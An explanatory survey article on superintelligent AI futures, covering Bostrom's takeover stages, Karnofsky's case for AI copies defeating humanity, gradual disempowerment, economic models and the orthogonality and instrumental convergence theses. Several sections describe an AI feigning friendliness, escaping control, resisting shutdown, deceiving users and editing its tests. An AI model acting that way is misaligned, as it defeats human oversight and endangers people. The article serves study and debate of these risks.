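# Long-run futures run by superintelligent AI, and what they would mean for human welfare

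## What a future run by superintelligent AI means

In a future run by superintelligent AI, AI systems rather than people would decide how to use most of the matter, energy and computing power within reach. People could still be alive, and some could be very comfortable, but large decisions, such as what to build and which planets to settle, would no longer require human agreement. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have discussed this possibility since the 1960s, largely as speculation, and still disagree about how likely it is and whether it would be a catastrophe.

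In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) describe how a future run by superintelligent AI might begin. They imagine cheap machines with general intelligence that can replace almost all human labour, including research and invention, except for work that customers specifically want a human to do. Economic growth then speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude, and technology approaches the limit of what is feasible. At that stage, self-replicating spacecraft could bring resources far beyond Earth into use. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume this scenario, without arguing that it will happen, and ask what good policy would look like if it did. Much of the literature is conditional in the same way.

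The *reachable resources* are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to, given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. That total is enormous but finite, so it makes sense to ask who controls most of it.

### The main terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of systems, far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. It could outdo the best chemists at chemistry, the best diplomats at negotiation, and the best experts in almost every other field. A chess program that beats the world champion is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

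Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book on the subject, allows for more than one kind of superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a system might think as a person does, only much faster, or it might do intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at all. It might also consist of many smaller intellects working together. A million well-organised copies of a moderately clever program might be enough, without any single giant mind.

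*Compute* is the capacity to carry out calculations. Whoever allocates a data centre's processors decides whether to use them to model proteins for a hospital or to train another AI system. In the long run, compute depends on matter to build processors and energy to run them, so controlling resources is nearly the same as controlling compute.

A *final goal* is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues only because it serves another goal. For a student who loves astronomy and takes a bar job to pay for a telescope, earning wages is an instrumental goal. An AI system with the final goal of proving theorems would likewise seek electricity only for as long as it needed power to prove them.

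*Misaligned AI* has goals that conflict with what its makers intended. Suppose developers want a system that makes patients well, but they train it by scoring the patients' records, and it comes to pursue good-looking records instead of the patients' health. The system is misaligned even though it has no wish to harm the patients.

The number of such systems that hold power also matters. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. This is a *single-power future*. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would be one example, and a democratic world republic could be another. A singleton could enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave a great variety of agents to pursue their own aims.

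In a *many-power future*, many AI systems of comparable strength compete, trade or fight. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagined trillions of them in some economic or military balance. He calls this "AI polytheism" and the single-power future "AI monotheism". Under a single power, the outcome depends entirely on one set of goals. People live happily if the system cares about them, but a system that cares only about paperclips turns them into paperclips. With many powers, the outcome depends on many sets of goals and on the effects of competition.

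In 2005 Bostrom thought a single power was more likely than not to emerge. He saw its appeal, because it could stop arms races and other contests that leave every side worse off. But a bad one would have no rivals to overtake it, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go. It might also be permanent, if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. *Lock-in* is the general term for fixing goals or institutions so firmly that they persist for a very long time.

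### Who does the work, and for whom

"Run by AI" can mean several things, and a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith removes much of the ambiguity. He separates the labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. In his example, parents hire a security guard to protect their children at night. The guard does the work, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. People rarely have reason to make this distinction in ordinary life because one person often fills all three roles, as when someone works to look after himself.

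Carlsmith thinks that once technology has gone as far as it can, biological humans will almost never be the most efficient workers at anything, and that people should openly acknowledge this. Human values need not lose their influence as a result, because AI systems could work on humans' behalf. In one common picture, everyone has an AI assistant that protects them and earns money for them to spend on whatever they care about. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and thinks it rests on assumptions one could question.

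The comparison is imperfect because parents can check whether the guard is asleep and can sack him, while someone who employs a superintelligence might be unable to monitor or dismiss it. So the example shows that AI could do all the work under human direction, but not whether anyone could keep that arrangement in place. Carlsmith also argues that good values might lose out in competition even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wished.

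AI systems could also value people and keep them safe without ever consulting them. Similarly, a zoo may employ people to care for gorillas, and its owners may sincerely value the gorillas, while the gorillas' wishes have almost no effect on what happens there.

### Four outcomes for people

These possibilities differ in whose values direct most resources and in what people are left with. Four outcomes cover most of the ground.

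| Outcome | Whose values direct most resources | What people have |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Those of the AI systems | Nothing, since no people remain |
| Disempowerment | Those of the AI systems | Their lives and a tiny share of resources, with no say over the rest |
| A real share with a say | Partly those of the AI systems, partly those of people | Substantial resources, and enough legal, political or bargaining power to affect large decisions |
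| AI that acts on human values | Those of people | Whatever those values call for, with AI systems doing the work |

The lines between these kinds of future are not sharp, and a world could change gradually from one to another. People might begin with a real share of the economy and a say in decisions, then see both shrink as the AI systems' part of the economy outgrows theirs.

Disempowerment covers an especially wide range of outcomes. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, he sometimes compares the fates of people and gorillas, two primates, one of which dominates the planet while the other is close to annihilation. Wild gorillas are disempowered, and they survive only as long as people leave them room. But disempowered people need not be poor, because a tiny share of a very large total can still be a lot.

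Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, divide the subject differently, by what experts predict. Some experts expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Others expect humanity to lose control of it, and to end up extinct or permanently disempowered. The remaining group expects AI to take over much human work without overturning civilisation, so that people stay in the economy even if only as consumers and owners of capital. (One of the paper's four authors, Andrea Miotti, also writes for the campaign group ControlAI.)

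Grouping extinction with disempowerment makes sense when the question is whether people keep control, but it hides large differences in how people fare. The phrase "human values" also leaves open whose values are meant. If one developer gains overwhelming power, as forecast, its AI may do exactly what some humans want, but those humans could be a single government or company. Everyone else might have no more say than they would under an AI with its own aims.

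### Where the idea came from

Discussions of superintelligent AI usually start with I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and the "intelligence explosion" that followed would leave human intelligence far behind.

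Good added that it would also be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would be taking advice about control from the thing they are trying to control.

One estimate held that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant. He also wondered whether a machine could feel pain. In today's vocabulary, he was asking whether a *digital mind*, one that runs on a computer, could be a *moral patient*, a being whose welfare counts morally for its own sake. Vernor Vinge's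 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* records Good's forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which proved wrong.

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) pushed the idea much further into the future, describing a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped its place. His argument was evolutionary and does not depend on a rebellion or a design fault. People already keep much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers, and machines do more each year to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can go on evolving without people and, in Moravec's view, human DNA will no longer be needed.

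Moravec did not mean this as a warning, and wrote that what awaited was not oblivion. Ten years later, Moravec (1998) judged that his near-term projections had held up pretty well, except for household robots, which had not arrived. He predicted that humanlike competence in a thousand-dollar computer would take another forty years.

Bostrom saw no firm reason to assume that evolutionary pressures always lead to desirable outcomes, a worry he developed in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. A single power appealed to him partly because it could change which traits succeed.

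By 2014 Bostrom had taken up Good's intelligence explosion and made surviving it his central problem. He wrote that machine intelligence might not even slow down when it reached the human level. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom put little weight on the pattern, though, and he conceded that the expected date of humanlike machines had moved back by a year every year. He was astonished that the founders of AI had given so little thought to the danger.

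### Late 2026

In November 2026 people inside the AI companies were discussing this future as something close. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with a man building AI at one of the big laboratories, who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He told Teslo that he did not prefer this, but that it was much better than everyone dying. After three weeks of living in San Francisco, she had found such thinking fairly common there. One unnamed engineer's view helps show how some insiders feel, but it is little evidence of how likely this future is. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, announced that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working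 with its chatbot Claude, had just claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Wang argued that AI research takes much less intellect than the hypothesis, so AI should soon be able to automate that research, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). ETV Bharat treated the problem as solved, but Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, which weakens Wang's argument for now. Wang does not regard the handover as inevitable, and he called the belief that superintelligence is bound to come a form of "lazy thinking" in his own industry. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) had already attacked that belief from outside the industry, as a story in which technology leaders cast themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from what they are building.

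## How AI systems could come to control most computing

Wang objected to a handover, in which people deliberately pass decisions to AI. AI systems could also seize control against people's wishes, or people could gradually lose influence as the economy and governments stop needing their work. These routes can overlap. For example, an army that hands its drones over to AI would make a seizure easier. But the routes depend on different conditions, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

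### Seizure

According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build an AI system that can help improve itself. It then becomes the main source of its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. Next it makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

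Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI system gain control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The system would not need all six at the start, because if it were very good at AI research, it could use that skill to build the others.

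The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that superintelligence would bring as much power as Bostrom expects. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks whether the right comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but does not control the mouse's life.

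This objection has less force against Holden Karnofsky's argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that are no cleverer than people but can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so once the first one exists, its makers could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would number over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to fit more copies onto the hardware they had.

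The number of copies depends on how much less computing it takes to run a system than to train it. Karnofsky took his estimates of both from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing as he estimated, there would be a few million copies at first, and people would have more time to respond.

Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. His argument therefore shows that a takeover attempt could succeed, but not whether the systems would make one. For a takeover to happen, the systems' goals would have to conflict with people's, enough systems would have to cooperate against the people they worked for, and they would have to become safe from shutdown before anyone stopped them.

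Karnofsky thinks that trying to unplug the servers would make a takeover harder but would probably not prevent it. AI systems could persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or pretend to do their normal work while using a company's machines for their own plans. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, where people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

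In the Cold Takes scenario, having many companies and governments with their own AI offers no protection, because the systems all cooperate. If even some were loyal to their owners, they could expose the plot or help defeat it. So how well this defence works depends on whether rival AI systems would have more in common with each other than with the people they serve.

### Losing influence by losing work

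People could also lose control without any plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. People exert some influence deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, but much of the rest comes from being needed. A coffee company, for example, has to pay its workers, who influence what firms produce by spending their wages on coffee and other things they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people this influence over what the economy produces.

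Firms would find it hard to limit their use of AI, because a company that insisted on close human supervision could lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions. Firms can copy an AI system using only computing power, instead of spending years training a human expert. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly do not apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes it easier to replace those who remain.

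Governments would face similar pressures. They now rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government with automated forces would no longer face that risk.

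Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, even an ideology ruinous for people could survive.

Protecting people in one of these areas can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone a generous income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. A later government could cut the payments and lose little by doing so.

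Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, perhaps much wealthier than today, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment could then be nearly free while housing was unaffordable.

The process could stop if people noticed it and acted together, though Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this. It could also stall by itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt it by causing unrest, or by leaving companies with too few customers to pay for new data centres. An economy in which AI systems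 mostly serve one another might not have this problem, but it would first have to get through the period when those systems still depended on human customers and consent.

### Why wages would stop keeping up

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the economic part of this scenario mathematically. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. He assumes that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) arrives and that total compute grows without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute.

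In his model, people and computers can both do any given kind of work:

*work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)*

Here α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. It might be small for bookkeeping and very large for therapy, but it is finite for every kind of work.

Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit could earn 3 cents if used for something else. The replacement costs $30, so no employer will pay the accountant more than $30 an hour. But her wage doesn't have to fall to zero, because every hour she works frees up $30 worth of compute. If she can do several kinds of work, she can earn the most by choosing the kind that takes the most compute to replace.

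Some jobs could remain entirely human. Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. A fixed number of people cannot do an ever-growing amount of bottleneck work, so computers eventually take on all of it. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where their wages are below the cost of automating it. Comparative advantage, the usual reason to expect people to keep some work, does not remove this limit on wages.

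In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output eventually becomes:

*output = A × (Q + H)*

If *Q* is the total amount of compute and *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human work, labour's share of income is *H ÷ (Q + H)*. When *Q* and *H* are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* grows to 10,000 while *H* stays the same, they receive about 1%. As long as each unit of compute still produces the same output, their wages have not fallen, but the economy has grown about fiftyfold and nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

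Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, 8 billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. Computing capacity would have to grow between about 8 million and 800 million times for labour's share to fall to 1%, if brain capacity is a fair guide to the computing power needed to replace human work. But Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, and at that level labour's share would be practically zero.

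The change could be gradual or sudden. If compute is scarce, companies automate one task at a time and workers move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and only the methods are missing, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a whole profession's pay.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they should not have to accept lower total wages outside it. He concedes that this argument fails if workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of these resources.

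Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's jobs are already partly automated, and full automation could leave workers worse off than they are now. Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. If compute stopped growing, labour's share of income would stop falling, perhaps while it was still large.

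Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace everything people do. Sports fans, for example, want to watch humans struggle and win, which a machine does not offer even if it plays better. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, and imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows its patient perfectly. His argument is more plausible for therapy than for sports. But Thompson and colleagues accept that the exceptions may not matter much to Restrepo's overall result, because the economy could grow without limit even if people always did some of the work.

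Restrepo's model is also relevant to the intelligence explosion in Bostrom's takeover scenario. When AI also does scientific research in the model, output grows faster than compute because some compute goes into finding better methods. Even then, growth becomes explosive only if the supply of compute grows explosively.

### Who would own the compute

Losing work is different from losing control, as Carlsmith's example of the security guard illustrates. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, who can be people. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. If they did not, a few owners might turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, as Thompson and colleagues warn. Most people would then have lost control to other people rather than to AI.

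To gain control through the economy, AI systems would have to own capital or make decisions for owners who had stopped paying attention. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possibilities. Even small AI holdings could matter if they grew faster than everyone else's.

Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%. Both earn a 10% return each year. People spend half their return on living well, so their capital grows by 5% a year, while the AI systems reinvest everything and theirs grows by 10%.

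| Year | Capital held by people | Capital held by AI systems | AI systems' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 117 | 9% |
| 99 | 12,399 | 12,528 | 50.3% |
| 150 | about 149,000 | about 1,618,000 | 92% |

The AI systems hold a majority after 99 years. In general, the time this takes is the logarithm of the starting ratio (99 to 1) divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the growth factors (1.10 to 1.05). If the AI systems started with a tenth as much capital, they would reach a majority only about 50 years later. The gap in growth rates matters more. If people spent only a fifth of their return, their capital would grow by 8% a year and they would keep their majority for about 250 years.

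By year 99, people's capital has grown about 125-fold, so they may not feel that anything has gone wrong despite their relative disempowerment. The AI systems only need to be more willing to save than people are, not better at investing.

Several things could prevent this. A law could bar AI systems from owning capital, though that would not help much if human owners let AI systems make all their decisions. A tax could remove the AI systems' advantage, and if both sides then grew at the same rate, the AI share would stay at 1%. The example also assumes that property rights and the gap in saving last for a century, which is a strong assumption in a fast-changing world.

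### Handing over decisions

A deliberate handover could be as small as letting AI choose a firm's suppliers or as large as giving it the final say over a country's laws. People in authority would have to believe that AI will decide better than they can, or that rivals will overtake them if they refuse. The handover must also become hard to reverse, because a minister who can still overrule and replace an AI system has only delegated some work to it. The minister gives up control when they no longer understand the system well enough to overrule it.

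Governments would have strong reasons to delegate decisions to AI. An AI system can process far more information than a human official and work without rest. It might take no bribes and build no power base, which would appeal especially to rulers who distrust their staff. Countries that relied on human planners could also fall behind militarily. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still vote on laws but rely on AI to draft them and to explain existing ones. These politicians would officially remain in charge, so it might be hard to tell when they had stopped governing.

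*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why companies might automate tasks even when they cannot check the results. More compute makes it cheaper for AI to do a task, but checking the work takes human time, which does not get cheaper in the same way. As a result, a growing number of tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that automates them anyway keeps the profits, while other people bear much of the harm from serious mistakes. Automating these tasks can therefore be a sensible choice for each company even as it makes the economy as a whole more dangerous.

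At the same time, there could be fewer people able to check the work. If a law firm gives its junior lawyers' work to AI, it saves money now, but in twenty years it will have few senior lawyers who can spot a bad contract. Experts also help train the AI systems that replace them by turning what they know into data. Using one AI system to check another may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors.

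Catalini and colleagues think this is avoidable. Governments could make unchecked work expensive by holding companies liable for the harm their AI systems do, and could pay for better checking tools and for training. If human checking remains essential, people who can do it will be scarce and well paid. This conflicts with Restrepo's picture, which assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including the checking. The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems can become trustworthy judges of each other's work.

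In late 2026, people building AI disagreed about whether handing control to AI was acceptable. Wang opposed it, while an engineer Teslo met preferred it to extinction. The engineer's argument depends on his claim that these are the only two options. If people could slow AI development, or keep the power to take decisions back from AI, avoiding extinction would not require them to give up control permanently.

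### How much computing is at stake

Control over computing on Earth could lead to control over far more of it elsewhere. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might capture a large part of the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts the Sun gives off. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each new batch would power the mining of material for the next. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the job would take about 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

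Armstrong and Sandberg make two broad assumptions: that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help. Nature already has self-copying machines, such as acorns, so the first assumption implies that engineers can build them too. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that the solar collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable energy.

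The swarm could then launch self-copying probes at other galaxies. The faster the probes travelled, the more galaxies they could reach before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range. They could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. These counts use an average density of bright galaxies and the standard account of how the universe expands. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) cautions that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could alter such scenarios dramatically.

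Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes for each galaxy at the highest speed, since dust would destroy most of them on the way. If each probe carried a 30-gram self-copying machine and braked with antimatter, launching them all would use the swarm's energy output for about two hours and twenty minutes. With 500-ton machines, it would take 4,390 years. The lighter design may be far too optimistic, but even 4,390 years is very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

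Bostrom estimates that these resources could support at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations in total, which would be enough to run 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. According to an Effective Altruism Forum entry edited by Pablo (2022), he puts the number of reachable stars at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. At the upper end, his total is about 10⁶⁵ operations for each star over its lifetime.

According to the passage from Bostrom's book reprinted in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, this requires probes that travel at 50–99% of the speed of light and a Dyson sphere around each star that collects most of its energy for as long as it shines. It also requires tiny mechanical computers that use close to the least energy physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Nobody has built anything like this, but he regards the total as a lower bound because better methods may exist.

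One of those methods is to wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the energy a computation needs is proportional to temperature, so the same energy could power more computing as the universe cools. On the other hand, Bostrom's total is based on the assumption that the observable universe contains no other civilisations. If others already control some of those galaxies, there is less for anyone from Earth to control.

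## Where the goals of such systems would come from

A superintelligence's final goals would determine what it does with so much computing. Karnofsky's argument left open whether AI systems would want to overthrow humanity. That depends on how people train them, and perhaps on whether becoming more intelligent changes what a mind wants.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis* because intelligence and goals can be pictured as two axes at right angles, with nearly every point on the graph representing a possible agent. For example, an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

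Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and his argument depends heavily on this definition. A satnav can plan a route to a hospital or a casino equally well, and improving its route-finding does not change where the driver wants to go. Similarly, a system that searches for the best plan can search on behalf of different goals. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

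The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely, so someone could accept it and still expect every superintelligence that people actually build to be kind. Bostrom expected it to be easier to make an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi than one with humanlike values. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, make this look less certain than it did in 2012, because they learn a great deal about human values from text, though they may not come to share them.

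### Whether intelligence leads to goodness

People have long hoped that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. This would be reliable only if there are moral facts, any such mind would discover them, and knowing them would be enough to make it act on them. David Hume denied the last condition because he thought beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire.

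Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, an agent could have a stronger desire that overrides them, or could be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his painful dental work for Tuesdays. If someone argues that "fully rational" minds are always good, Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence might not be fully rational in that sense and would be just as powerful.

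This is an argument that a brilliant mind could have terrible goals. It provides little evidence about how likely people are to build one, which is the subject of the most interesting recent challenge.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, until recently ran a £59 million programme at the UK research agency ARIA for containing AI that nobody could trust. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a January 2026 debate with Gabriel Alfour, he accepts that an AI can be skilled at strategy without being skilled at morality. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, helped to convince him of that. But he now thinks that, in practice, the most efficient way to build a capable strategist is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including "good", and then correct them until they fit together better. He believes that the best models grasped the concept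 of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no longer merely copy what people say about it. In a companion dialogue with Vals, he said he found it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

Alfour doubts that "good" is a single thing a model could grasp. If morality were like calculating integrals, he would expect agreed definitions and whole classes of solved problems by now. Dalrymple answers that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that the right to life and the rule of law may be similar early solutions in morality. Alfour replies that such rights come with so many qualifications that people plainly do not understand them yet.

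They also disagree about what the models' behaviour shows. Alfour says that models contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and that they regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agrees that they often deceive users, but he compares them to a student who understands calculus, still makes mistakes in the exam, and will improve with practice. More worryingly, Alfour suggests that a model can learn what people *think* is good more easily than what is good. Such a model would get better at winning approval, and its failures would become harder to notice.

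Dalrymple's evidence cannot easily rule this out. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he has asked each new model since GPT-2 private questions to see whether it is becoming wise. Largely because of the answers, he has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom from above 70% in 2022 to under 5%. But a model that had learned to sound wise could give the same answers as one that had discovered moral truth. He admits that he cannot "transfer the evidence" to others and suggests that they talk to the models themselves.

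His verdicts on particular models also fit poorly with the idea that intelligence brings goodness. He considers Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction, and its successor Fable 5 a recovery. He also holds that some kinds of training improve a model's character and others corrupt it. If so, a more capable model is good only if its developers train it well. This is a much weaker claim than the claim that intelligent minds converge on moral truth.

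In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) reaches a hopeful conclusion without relying on moral facts. No computer could work out every consequence of every possible action (the *frame problem*), so he argues that a mind needs some sense of what matters to narrow them down. Language models get theirs from human writing, which is full of human values, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. Even if most of this is right, a system could understand human values without sharing them. Con artists, for example, need to understand very well what matters to their victims, but they do not want what their victims want. Knowing human values helps a system with almost any task that involves people, including harmful ones.

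### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if it could want almost anything, because certain instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He credits Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea in 2008. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives" and said they would be present in any advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people pursue some instrumental goals, such as filing their tax returns, without an urge to do so.

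An AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems has a reason to stay switched on even if it does not fear death, because it cannot prove anything while it is off. Heylighen also argues that living things evolved to keep themselves going, while a language model makes outputs for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no motive to preserve itself or dominate anyone. That may well be true of its final goals, but a prompt can give it a goal that takes months to achieve, and from then on it has an instrumental reason to keep running.

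How strong this reason is depends on the circumstances. Suppose the theorem-prover has a 90% chance of proving a theorem if it stays on. If it accepts being shut down, a replacement has a 60% chance of proving the theorem. If it resists and fails, nobody will prove it. Resisting is then worthwhile only if

*chance that resistance succeeds × 0.9 > 0.6*

so the system should resist only if it expects to succeed more than two times in three. A weak system would let people switch it off, and a powerful one with exactly the same goal would not. For this reason, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

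Resources are useful in a similar way, even for goals that sound modest. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then use spare resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. An agent that cared only about its home planet could want distant galaxies for the computers and defences it could build there. Even an impatient agent might keep expanding. If it cares much less about later years, it also cares less about the resources it will spend in them, so launching another probe can still look worthwhile when the time comes.

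There are exceptions. An agent whose goal ends tonight has little use for a probe that arrives in a million years. A system whose goal is to keep people in charge has a reason to accept shutdown, since resisting would defeat that goal. Gathering resources can also use up more than it yields, especially with present technology, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. Intelligence is not always useful either. The sea squirt swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain. Bostrom also concedes that the possible existence of rival superintelligences complicates the picture in ways that people do not yet understand.

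Heylighen thinks the frame problem rules out instrumental convergence, because nothing could compute what a realistic goal requires in every situation. But an agent doesn't have to calculate the best possible plan to see that money or electricity would be useful, since people see this without doing so.

### How training forms goals

Developers begin by training a large language model to predict text, without writing a final goal into it. The model guesses what comes next in a passage, and the training program adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Learning what a nurse, a fraudster or a grieving father wants helps the model predict what they would write. After this stage, the model can continue a text in any of their voices, and it is hard to identify one goal as its own.

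In the next stage, developers have the model attempt tasks and reward it with a higher score for doing better. The score can come from people who rate its answers, an AI model that applies written principles, or an automatic check such as software tests. Training strengthens whatever led to a high score, but several different goals can lead to the same score. Suppose a model is rewarded when the programs it writes pass their tests. Its goal might become writing programs that work, passing the tests, or simply getting a high score. These goals all produce the same behaviour while the tests are good and the model cannot tamper with them, but they lead to different behaviour if it finds a way to edit the tests.

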